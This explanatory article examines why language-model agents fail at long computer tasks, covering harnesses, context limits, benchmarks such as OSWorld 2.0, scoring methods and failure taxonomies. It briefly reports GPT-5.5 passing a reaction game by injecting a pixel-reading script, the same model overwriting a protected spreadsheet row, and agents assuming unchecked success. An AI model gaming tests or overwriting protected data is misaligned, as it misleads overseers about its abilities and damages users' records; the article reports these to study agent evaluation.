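# Why language-model agents struggle with long computer tasks, and how long improvement might take

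## How an agent works on a computer and how its work is scored

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer under the direction of a language model. The model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given a task, the model chooses an action, such as a mouse click or a typed command. Other software performs the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. This repeats until the model stops. Several companies sell such agents, and people use them to browse the web, manage files, write programs and operate desktop applications. Agents do much better on short tasks than on long ones, in which dozens or hundreds of steps depend on one another.

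An expense claim can be a long job in this sense. An employee has attended a conference and given a university talk on the same trip, and she asks an agent to claim back the registration fee, flights and lodging through her employer's reimbursement portal. This example is adapted from *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks for testing agents.

The information the agent needs is scattered across the computer. The employer's travel policy, open on the screen, lists an account code for each kind of expense. The receipts are in her inbox. One, for four nights' lodging, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, a $260.61 service fee and $247.38 in tax, for a total of $2,353.99. Her bank's web page shows what she paid. Her employee number and cost centre appear only in a report she filed for an earlier trip. Partway through the work, a new email arrives that changes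 the claim. Suppose the host has refunded one night at $461.50, so the correct amount is now $1,892.49.

### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop. The developer's software first sends the model the user's instruction and a list of the tools it may use. Anthropic supplies 17 tools for controlling a desktop, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and zooming in. If the model asks for a screenshot and receives a picture of the employee's inbox, that picture is its observation. Some tools return text instead, such as the output of a command. The model then writes some reasoning, perhaps that the message from the lodging host probably contains a receipt, followed by a tool call. This is a request in a fixed format, such as a left click 512 pixels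 from the left edge and 742 from the top.

The software around the model reads its request, performs the click and sends back the result, because the model has no connection to the computer. The next screenshot shows the open receipt, and the next turn begins from there. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool or reaches a turn limit set by the developer.

One such cycle is a step, and a step can include several tool calls. A single reply might contain calls to click the amount field, type a number and take a new screenshot. This saves time, but the model commits to typing the number before it has seen where the click landed. Anthropic tells developers to run such calls in order and to cancel the rest once one fails. But a click on the wrong field doesn't count as a failure, because the software clicked where the model specified, so the next call still runs and types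 the number into the wrong box.

The software around the model is the harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness settles, including what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the agent recovers from failures and when it may stop. A harness can be tiny. Of the eleven programming harnesses whose source code Barbaste and colleagues read, the smallest has about 100 lines and consists of little more than a loop, a single command-line tool, a list of past messages and limits on cost and steps. The largest runs to about a million. Two agents with the same model can therefore perform differently, and a test score describes the pair. (Test designers also speak of an evaluation harness, which is a different thing: it runs a finished agent against a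 set of tasks.)

The harness matters in long tasks mainly because of the context window, the amount of text and images the model can process at once. The model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness has to resend any information the model needs about earlier steps. That record grows quickly. Anthropic estimates that a screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units used to measure a model's input, each a word or part of a word in text), so 300 screenshots would take up roughly 300,000 to 540,000 tokens, before any text.

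Harnesses therefore discard or condense older material. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents repair their errors, keeps only the 20 latest screenshots and reports that most agent frameworks set a similar limit. In the run of the expense task that Yuan and colleagues trace, the agent opens the lodging receipt at step 102 and starts on the claim form at step 290. Under a 20-screenshot limit, the harness would have dropped the image of the receipt long before then, and the model would still have the total only if it had written it down. Whatever the agent has typed into the portal, including any errors, stays there even after the screenshots are dropped.

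Deleting old pictures also has drawbacks. Anthropic advises developers against it for its newest models, because it invalidates the reasoning that the model produced after the deleted picture. It recommends smaller pictures and compaction instead. Compaction replaces part of the record with a summary, which may drop the one figure that the form needs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim of giving the model everything useful, and nothing irrelevant or misleading, at every step. That aim is sensible but hard to meet, because nobody reading the travel policy at step 9 can be sure which of its details will matter 280 steps later.

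An agent can act on a computer through the graphical interface most people use, with windows, buttons and a mouse pointer, or through the command line, which takes typed commands and returns text. Hu and colleagues describe agents that use the graphical interface to look at an application and the command line to do precise or bulk work, with both acting on the same files and records. In the expense run, the agent clicks through the portal but writes a short program to assemble the three documents that the claim needs as attachments.

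A click needs exact coordinates, small print may be illegible until the model zooms in, and the screen can change between the screenshot and the click. A command returns exact text and can process forty receipts as easily as one. But it returns only what the model asked for, so its output will not include a warning that pops up in the portal.

### What the claim demands of the agent

The agent first has to plan, which means deciding what to do and in what order. Before filling in the form, it should read the policy to get the account codes and find the old report to get the employee number, which the form's first page requires. It must have the attachments ready before it can submit the form.

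State tracking means keeping a correct record of the state, which is everything about the computer and the task that affects what the agent should do next. For the expense claim, this includes which receipts the agent has matched to bank charges, which lines of the form are complete, and which amount is currently correct. Some of this is hidden state, such as the employee number, which neither the instruction nor the current screen shows. When the refund email arrives, one entry in the record becomes false. The agent has to notice the email and revise a figure it may have entered a hundred steps earlier.

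An agent can understand the whole task and still fail at exact tool use, which means entering the right values in the right fields. For example, it must enter the lodging total as 2,353.99, not 1,846.00, in the amount field rather than the one below it, and under the policy's code for subsistence (10148) rather than the one for airfare (10120).

The agent also has to check its work. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the results, and suggests that developers instruct it to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. This catches a missed click, but not an amount that was right when the agent typed it and became wrong after the refund. To catch that error, the agent has to review the finished claim against the evidence. If the evidence conflicts and nothing on the computer resolves the conflict, it should ask the employee.

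These abilities are hard to tell apart from the result alone. Suppose the agent submits the claim for $2,353.99 despite the refund. It may have missed the email, typed the correction into the wrong field, or planned its work without a return to the inbox before submitting. A final review could have caught any of these mistakes. The submitted form looks the same in every case, so researchers who want to know the cause must read the trajectory, the full record of the run.

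### Scoring the result

Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. In *OSWorld* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, each task starts with particular files and windows in place, and a script written for that task inspects the computer's state at the end. Yuan and colleagues also score the final state, but in more detail, with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The agent may therefore do the work in any order. Most checkpoints are mechanical comparisons, but for questions such as whether an email suits its purpose, a second language model works through a yes-or-no checklist.

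The evidence given to such a judge affects the score. Hu and colleagues give theirs terminal output and tool calls as well as screenshots, because a judge with only screenshots would miss much of what an agent did by typing commands.

Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement, and the partial score is the average share of a task's requirements that it met. Suppose an agent files three expense claims with ten requirements each and meets ten, nine and eight of them. Its binary completion is 33% and its partial score is 90%. Some benchmarks also weight the requirements. If the correct amount counts three times as much as each of the nine others, a claim with only the amount wrong scores 9 out of 12, or 75%.

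An accounts department will send back a claim with a wrong amount, so binary completion is closer to what an employer cares about. But it gives no credit for partial work, so a claim that lacks one attachment scores the same as one the agent never began.

Unlike either of these figures, the time horizon takes the length of a task into account. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, times them, and estimates how long the other tasks would take. It then has an agent attempt each task six times. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results to predict the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. For example, if an agent's curve is at 80% for tasks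 of 20 minutes, 50% for tasks of two hours and 20% for tasks of twelve hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is 20 minutes.

The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the files might finish a two-hour task much sooner. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a horizon measured on them may not carry over to expense claims. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but it may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others.

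The parts of a long-horizon task also have to depend on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, processing three hundred unrelated taxi receipts would not be a long-horizon task, however tedious it was.

### Repeated runs and training

An agent may do the same task differently each time, because the model's choice of words is partly random. Testers therefore often run each task several times, and they have to decide how to count the results. In the invented example below, an agent attempts four expense claims three times each.

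| Claim | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success |
| B | success | failure | success |
| C | failure | failure | success |
| D | failure | failure | failure |

The agent succeeds in 6 of 12 runs, an average of 50%. If a claim counts as solved when at least one of its runs succeeds, the agent solves A, B and C and scores 75%. Hu and colleagues report this score as Pass@3. If all of a claim's runs must succeed, the agent solves only A and scores 25%.

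The right count depends on what happens to the failed attempts. Requiring at least one success is fair when someone can easily recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, for example by running a program's tests. It overstates how well an agent files expense claims, because the employer receives the bad claims too. The strictest count is better if the agent will file claims every month without review, because it comes closest to measuring reliability, meaning how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task.

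Automatic scoring is also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a scorer such as the script at the end of an expense task grades each attempt, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the script checks the amount but ignores the attachments, its scores will not help teach the model to attach the receipts.

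## What current agents finish and what they leave undone

When Xie, Zhang and colleagues released *OSWorld* in 2024, people could complete about 72% of its tasks and the best model could complete 12%. The typical task takes a person about two minutes. In August 2026, the top agent scored 90.2% on a revised version of the benchmark, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% using only the graphical interface.

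Agents do far worse on long tasks than on short ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the shorter tasks in the original OSWorld, but it completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* when Yuan and colleagues tested it in June 2026. No other model they tested did better. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median in the original, and almost 70% of the tasks take more than an hour.

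Yuan and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard because their steps depend on one another, so they rejected jobs that string unrelated subtasks together. They built working copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that every run starts from the same state. In ten tasks the situation changes while the agent is working, as in the expense claim task, when the refund email arrives. In six, the agent should stop and ask a simulated user for something it can't find. Two people completed each task from start to finish before it entered the set. The team also ran several agents on the tasks, partly to find loopholes, such as a script that would accept a driving route when the task asked for a walking one.

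Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task when it could make only one per step, compared with about 30 steps per task in the original benchmark. The number of calls depends on the agent as well as the task. The same model made 597 calls when it could send several at once, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 150. Opus 4.8 in its best configuration cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it completed.

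### The newest scores and their conditions

Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the *OSWorld 2.0* benchmark, publishes a leaderboard for it. In late November 2026 the top entry was Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning effort, with 44.3% binary completion and a 77.7% partial score. A second entry for the same model at the same effort, also with batched tool calls, had 31.4% and 68.3%. Every effort setting of Opus 5 appeared twice, and the paired entries differed by 3 to 13 points in binary completion.

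The entries don't list which release of the tasks was used, and differences between releases may explain the gaps. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores and their conditions, the benchmark's June and August releases differ in tasks and grading. It lists the lower Opus 5 score as Snorkel's own run under the usual limit of 500 steps. The higher score is therefore harder to interpret, and anyone who quotes 44.3% as the state of the art should say so.

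The benchmark's official leaderboard is little help with newer models. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in early September that nobody had updated the official one since 25 June. Most later figures come from companies testing their own models under conditions they chose. The newest scores, 55% binary and 89% partial on a benchmark called OSWorld 2.1, are from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The table sets these results beside the June one. Details of the test conditions come mainly from Steel.dev.

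| Agent | Binary | Partial | Tasks and conditions | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, 500 steps, batched calls | Benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Release not stated, 500 steps, batched calls | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Release not stated, batched calls | Not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's own harness | Meta |
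| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | August release, offline subset, simulated delays | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | August release, offline subset, Google's harness, best of three runs | Google |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with modified tasks and grading | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% | 89% | Version 2.1 | Anthropic |

Leaving out the online tasks may not affect scores much. Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the offline subset in a comparison OpenAI published, and 70.6% in Anthropic's own test. A change of benchmark version could matter more. Mowshowitz reports that the best earlier Claude model scores 53% and 87% on version 2.1, only two points below Fable 5.2 on each measure, so much of the apparent jump from Fable 5.1 may have nothing to do with the new model.

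A cautious estimate is that the best agents of late 2026 finish between 30% and just over 50% of these tasks, depending on the version and the tester. They are not especially slow. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for GPT-5.6, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*.

### Completion by task length

Yuan and colleagues also grouped the June models' results by how long the tasks take a person. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take under 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the plotted models completed any longer ones. The overall decline is more reliable than any single figure, because the 108 tasks are split into several groups, each small enough that one more success would raise its completion rate by several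 points.

Newer agents must be able to complete some tasks that take more than an hour. Only about 30% of the tasks take under an hour, so an agent that completes 44.3% of all tasks must complete at least a fifth of the longer ones, even if it completes every shorter one. Even the lower Opus 5 figure, 31.4%, implies some success on the longer tasks. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the agent can finish a three-hour task.

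Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Yuan and colleagues called a task hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 30% on it. By that standard 76% of the tasks that take a person over two hours were hard, as one would expect. But so were 44% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, and only 11% of those were easy for agents. (This group is probably small, since all its shares are ninths.)

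Some of these short tasks require quick reactions or good visual judgment. In a hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up drifts across the screen. A person closes it easily, but an agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot. Yuan and colleagues conclude that METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software work, carry over only partly to general computer use. That seems right for tasks like this one, but the point is weaker for office work on a screen that stays still.

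### Professional work beyond the desktop

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of occupations. More than 250 industry experts helped develop over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields. In one task, the agent must calculate legal fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. Agents can use the command line, write code and search the web, and Yuan and colleagues count only 34% of the public tasks as relying mainly on graphical software. The benchmark therefore tests long professional work more than the ability to control a screen.

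A task counts as passed only if the agent completed all of it. Snorkel AI, which also hosts this leaderboard, says that programs compare the agent's output with hidden reference answers and that no language model acts as judge. It reports partial credit separately.

Published pass rates on *Agents' Last Exam* vary widely because they cover different tasks and agents. The paper's abstract reports an average below 1% on the hardest tier of tasks, and another copy of the abstract reports 2.6%. These averages include many combinations of model and harness. The higher figures are the best agents' results on a public set of mixed difficulty. On Snorkel AI's archived board, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, with partial-credit scores of 63.2% and 59.3%. By late November, the leaders on version 1.1 were Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%, Qwen 4 at 46.7% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9%.

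More recently, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had set a record on this benchmark, 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) makes clear that this lead is in partial credit, so it doesn't follow that the model finishes more of the tasks.

AA-Briefcase, another test of professional work, has no pass mark. A judge assesses the finished documents, and each agent receives an Elo rating, as in chess, that ranks it relative to the others. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5.5 still rates above the newer Fable 5.2 on it. A buyer can tell from such a rating which agent's memo is better, but not whether either memo is good enough to send.

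Pass rates on some other professional benchmarks are much lower. MBABench 2.0 tests agents on 101 expert-written tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra led the results on Snorkel AI's site in late November, passing 15.8% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness, twice its 7.9% in ChatGPT. On the same site, the best agents passed 25.1% of a set of financial workflows and 21.2% of a general workplace set.

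### When a safety fallback affects the score

Agents lose some benchmark points because of safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior, but Fable 5 hands the work over to the weaker Opus 4.8 when a safety classifier flags something during a run. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Both scored 85.0% on the short desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified. The handover probably explains the gap on command-line tasks, where requests are more likely to resemble hacking.

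A leaderboard can also leave such tasks out. IBTimes UK reports that in the comparison between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable 5.2's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model had taken over. The exclusion could change which model ranks first. Fable 5.2's leading pass rate of 46.9% matches 53 passes in 113 tasks, and Qwen 4's 46.7% matches 57 in 122. If the nine excluded tasks counted as failures, Fable 5.2 would drop to 43.4%, behind both Qwen 4 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

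### Most of a task but not all of it

The binary and partial scores together show how close an agent came to finishing the tasks it failed. A completed task has a partial score of 100%, so an agent with 44.3% binary completion and a 77.7% partial score must have averaged about 60% on the tasks it did not complete. The same calculation gives 43% for Opus 4.8 in June and about 76% for Fable 5.2 on version 2.1.

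The two measures can also rank agents differently. Simular, a company that helped create OSWorld 2.0, reports a partial score of 73.0% for its own agent, compared with 66.9% for Muse Spark 1.3. But Simular's agent completes fewer tasks, 28.3% against 32.0%. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because that measure separates them better, while the research organisation Epoch AI charts the share of tasks fully completed, so the two sites may show different leaders.

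In Yuan and colleagues' analysis of one run per task, GPT-5.5 made some progress on more tasks than Opus 4.7 but fully completed slightly fewer. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 on 31%. Agents that reasoned more still left most tasks unfinished. Among the strongest agents, a sixfold increase in the text they produced was associated with a gain of about five points in partial score, but completion did not exceed about 20%.

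In one task, the agent must record approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues change the rules by chat message. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one colleague's approval. Both runs failed, but the two errors need very different fixes.

### How researchers classify the failures

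Several teams have sorted failed runs by cause. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In their project, HORIZON, they lengthen tasks in a controlled way to see how the failures change.

They define a task's intrinsic horizon, H\*, as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it. Buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, has an H\* of 8, however long an agent flounders. They lengthen tasks in two ways:

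- Depth extension inserts extra steps that the agent cannot skip. An operating-system task might gain one or two permission checks at a time, and a database task two or three filtering operations.
- Breadth extension joins k separate tasks into one. The new horizon is H₁\* + H₂\* + … + Hₖ\* + ε, where ε is the extra work of switching between the tasks and checking that one has not disturbed another.

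Breadth extension is a questionable way to make a task long, because if ε is small, the result is closer to a collection of unrelated small tasks than to one long task. Wang and colleagues used it for the web and robot tasks, so their results on those tasks are weaker evidence about long chains of dependent steps.

Their seven categories of failure are:

- environment: the agent does not notice that something has changed, such as a renamed database column;
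- instruction: it misreads the request, or fills a gap in it without asking;
- false assumption: it takes something for granted, such as which files belong to the user;
- planning error: it chooses the wrong action or order, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer has finished;
- history error accumulation: early mistakes carry over into later steps;
- memory limitation: the agent's memory cannot hold or supply what it needs;
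- catastrophic forgetting: it loses a constraint that it had earlier.

A failed run can belong to several categories. For example, an agent may plan badly because it forgot a constraint, in which case a better record of constraints would help more than training in planning.

A language model applied these labels to the full collection of more than 3,100 runs, and Wang and colleagues checked its labels against human ones on 40 of them. They used κ, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The model's agreement with the human labels was 0.84, but the people's agreement with one another was only 0.61, so the categories are evidently open to interpretation. The check also covered only a small share of the runs.

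Planning and memory failures became dominant as the tasks grew longer. Wang and colleagues infer that larger models alone will not be enough, and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. The need for better methods is plausible, but the mix of failures doesn't show that larger models will be insufficient. A stronger model could make far fewer errors of every kind while planning errors remained the most common. Wang and colleagues also tested models well behind those in the table of scores above.

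In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found six clusters of problems: errors in calling tools and setting their parameters, failures to plan and to meet constraints, decline over long tasks as context accumulates, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and invalid measurement, which is a fault in the tests. They also found that success on separate subtasks often does not lead to success on the whole task, and that adding more software around the model does not consistently make it more reliable. Some of the papers date from 2023, so the review is better evidence that these failures recur than of how common they are now.

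In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks. The models were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-5.4 Mini and three versions of Qwen3. Their scheme divides failures into three categories: planning and acting, monitoring what is happening, and evaluating the outcome. It links each type of failure to skills such as state tracking and self-correction.

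The table takes five errors an agent could make on the expense claim and matches each to the closest category in the three schemes.

| Error | Wang and colleagues | Albayaydh and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no plan to recheck the inbox | planning error | planning and constraints | action and plan |
| Types the amount into the wrong field | planning error (wrong action) | tool calls and parameters | action and plan |
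| Misses the refund email | environment | no close match | monitoring |
| Forgets an account code it read earlier | catastrophic forgetting | decline over long tasks | monitoring |
| Submits the form without reviewing it | no close match | no close match | outcome evaluation |

All three schemes cover bad plans and losing track of information, even though the teams studied different models and tasks. They differ most on unchecked work. Only *TRACE* has a category for it, although Yuan and colleagues also list poor verification among the recurring failures on OSWorld 2.0. A team without such a category has to classify an agent's failure to check a form as something else, perhaps planning, so the finding that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks depends partly on the labels available.

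## Keeping track of state during a task

Whether an agent misses the refund email or forgets an account code, its beliefs about the claim no longer match what is on the computer. Control engineers and roboticists model such problems as partly observed processes, which lets them define state tracking exactly.

At step t, the computer is in a true state, sₜ, which includes the contents of the inbox, the bank's records and every field of the claim form. The agent never sees all of this state. It receives an observation, oₜ, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action, aₜ. The computer then moves to a new state, sₜ₊₁, which depends on the old state, the action and anything that other people or programs did in the meantime.

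Because the agent can't see the state, it has to work from a belief, bₜ, which gives a probability to every state the computer might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done so far:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

After each action and new observation, an ideal agent would update its belief like this:

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum gives the probability that the action and outside events have left the computer in each state. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. When the agent reads the refund email, nearly all the probability moves to states in which the correct lodging amount is $1,892.49. If the agent instead goes two hundred steps without checking the inbox, it should become less sure that $2,353.99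 is correct, because a refund could have arrived unseen.

State tracking means keeping this belief accurate for the parts of the state that affect the task. A language-model agent's belief is implicit in the text and images in its context and in how the model interprets them, rather than computed with the formula. Researchers therefore have to infer it from what the agent writes and does.

Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, divide the state of a desktop computer into five parts:

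- what is visible on the screen;
- the internal state of applications, such as which field will receive typed text and whether a document has unsaved changes;
- lasting data, such as saved files and attachments;
- the condition of running programs, which may have frozen;
- the task itself, including any corrections and safety limits.

Very different states can look almost the same in a screenshot. A saved document may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar.

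### How it differs from recall, planning and knowledge

Suppose the agent can quote both the lodging receipt and the refund email word for word but still enters $2,353.99. The correct amount is now $1,892.49, which appears in neither message and has to be worked out from both. Since the agent remembers both messages, it has failed only at state tracking.

An agent can misremember text while still keeping accurate track of the task's state. For example, it might enter the airfare under 10148 instead of 10120 because it misremembers the policy, even though the policy has not changed and the agent has an accurate record of which lines are complete and which amounts are current. Tests that hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model to find it measure recall of text, so a model could score perfectly on them and still file the outdated amount.

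The agent fails only at planning if it knows that the claim has no attachments and that the portal locks a claim on submission, but submits it anyway, intending to add them later. It fails only in general knowledge if every figure in its record is right, but it claims a hotel's card authorisation as a second charge because it doesn't know that the authorisation is a temporary hold.

### The kinds of difficulty in long tasks

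*OSWorld 2.0* labels each of its 108 tasks with the kinds of difficulty it contains. There are ten kinds, and a task has 2.7 of them on average.

| Kind of difficulty | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | reconcile facts from several places, such as emails and bank records |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | judge positions, shapes or timing exactly |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | find required facts that the instruction doesn't give |
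| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | keep many rows, records or events correct |
| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | decide which of several contradictory records counts |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | edit or check images, video, audio or 3D models |
| Tutorial following | 22 | extract a procedure from a guide, a video or earlier work |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | revise the plan when new information arrives |
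| Streaming interaction | 6 | act on a screen that keeps changing |
| Proactive interaction | 6 | notice a gap or flaw and ask the user |

Four of these bear directly on state tracking: inferring unstated facts, following many items, resolving conflicting records and noticing changes made by others.

Agents can sometimes infer where an unstated fact must be. In the expense run, the agent opened an old report at step 139 and found the employee number there. In another task, the agent has to complete an application for a document that a foreign student needs for a US visa. A bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. The instruction doesn't mention a shortfall, so the agent has to compare the two figures. Some weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking for the missing evidence. Opus 4.7 noticed the gap, asked the simulated user about it and checked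 the corrected certificate before submitting the form. Yuan and colleagues use this case to illustrate proactive interaction, but it also depends on inference, because the agent has to infer the gap before it can ask about it.

To track many items, an agent needs a separate entry in its record for each one. In one task, MiniMax M3 had to collect job applicants' CVs. It identified the applicants correctly but delivered only one of the expected files. Some applicants had sent their material by email, and other files were behind links or passwords, so a single rule for finding CVs would not have worked. The agent also did not keep track of which applicants it still had to deal with.

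When two records conflict, both are usually still on the computer and neither has a warning on it. *STATEACT* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent had to set the status of 40 sales leads. The agent took one status from an old record that a newer email had superseded. A separate check at the end caught the mistake, and the agent corrected it. Always trusting the newest record would also be unsafe, because the sender of a newer email may have no authority over the matter.

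Changes made by other people are even harder to track, because the agent may have no reason to look for them. In the purchase-order task, a manager sets spending rules in a team chat. While the agent is reading a colleague's request, a notification appears about an exception for a camera. Later the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different approved supplier. A $1,500 item that the agent correctly rejected earlier might now qualify, so the agent has to revisit its earlier decisions. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the later corrections, but it altered a protected row and missed a late approval, which Opus 4.7 also missed.

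### Finding the difficulty that caused a failure

A low score on tasks with conflicting records doesn't show that the conflicts caused it, because the agent may have failed before it reached them. An agent may also earn full marks while avoiding the difficulty a task is meant to test. For example, GPT-5.5 reached the passing score in a browser game of quick reactions by inserting a script that read the game's pixels and pressed the keys, so its score is not evidence that it can react to a moving screen.

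Yuan and colleagues therefore examined the runs of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3. For each difficulty in each task, they used one of three labels:

- handled: the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly by a workaround that suited the task;
- blocked: the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it;
- untested: the agent never reached it, failed for an unrelated reason or took a shortcut around it.

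GPT-5.5's game counts as untested. Opus 4.7's visa application counts as handled because the marks it lost were due to a fault in the scoring script. Such labels are better evidence than raw scores of what an agent can't do, since they exclude failures unrelated to the ability being assessed and successes that don't demonstrate it.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that all current agents are weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state, and name the four demands described above. Their raw scores don't support their further claim that these are the lowest-scoring kinds of difficulty. GPT-5.5's partial score was 50.6% on tasks with many items and 51.4% on tasks with conflicting records, both above its overall 49.5%. Its lowest was 37.5%, for following tutorials. Opus 4.7 had its second-highest partial score on tasks with many items. So the evidence for a special weakness in tracking state comes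 from the labels and the individual trajectories.

The paper doesn't say who assigned the labels, and "failed because of it" is a judgement about cause based on a single run. A firmer test would compare how often the agent succeeds at the same task with and without the difficulty, such as a refund email.

### When the evidence goes and its effects stay

By the time an agent reviews the expense claim, the lodging receipt may have dropped out of its context, while the amount it typed is still in the form. Suppose the agent misread the receipt and entered $1,846.00, the price before fees and tax, in both its notes and the form. The two figures match because they come from the same misreading. The form is very weak evidence of the correct amount, because the agent filled it in itself. If the agent treats the form as an independent record, it will become more confident in the amount without any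 new information.

The original evidence, such as a receipt in the inbox, is often still on the computer, and the agent can reopen it in a few steps. But the agent has to recognise that it needs to, and a summary that reads "lodging entered and checked" gives it no reason to. Other evidence, such as a notification that disappears after a few seconds, is harder to recover because an agent that missed it may not know which channel to search.

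Yuan and colleagues report that agents often keep what they have learned only in compressed reasoning, so details from early in a task can be lost before they are needed. The expense run lasted 493 steps and earned a partial score of 76%. The agent had read the policy near the start and submitted a nearly complete claim, but it got details of the daily allowance wrong and failed to attach some images. Researchers can't fully determine from the trajectory whether a detail had left the context or was still there but the model didn't use it. They would need to repeat the run with the missing text restored to find out.

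### Detecting a change between screenshots

Pillai and colleagues test whether models can work out what happened between two views of a screen, a narrower skill that state tracking depends on. People carried out office tasks on a Linux desktop while software recorded the screen and every click and keystroke. In 463 test items, a model receives three shuffled screenshots, which may be minutes of work apart, and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of the items, one screenshot is a decoy from another recording, and the model isn't told whether an item contains one.

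Random guessing would get 8.3% of the items right. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, got 65.1% of the items without a decoy and 65.7% of those with one. Claude Opus 4.8 was best at spotting decoys, at 97.1%, but in the same configuration it got the whole answer right only 51.4% of the time. When it identified the decoy, it put the remaining two screenshots in the right order about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Telling models what the task was helped them find decoys but slightly reduced their accuracy in ordering the other screenshots. More reasoning made little difference.

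In another 1,550 items, the model sees the screen just before and after a single action and has to name the action. Models were good at recognising clicks. The best model reproduced typed text exactly in 84.4% of cases, but no model got the exact keys right for more than 46.4% of keyboard commands. A command such as Ctrl+S may change almost nothing on the screen, which leaves the model little evidence of it.

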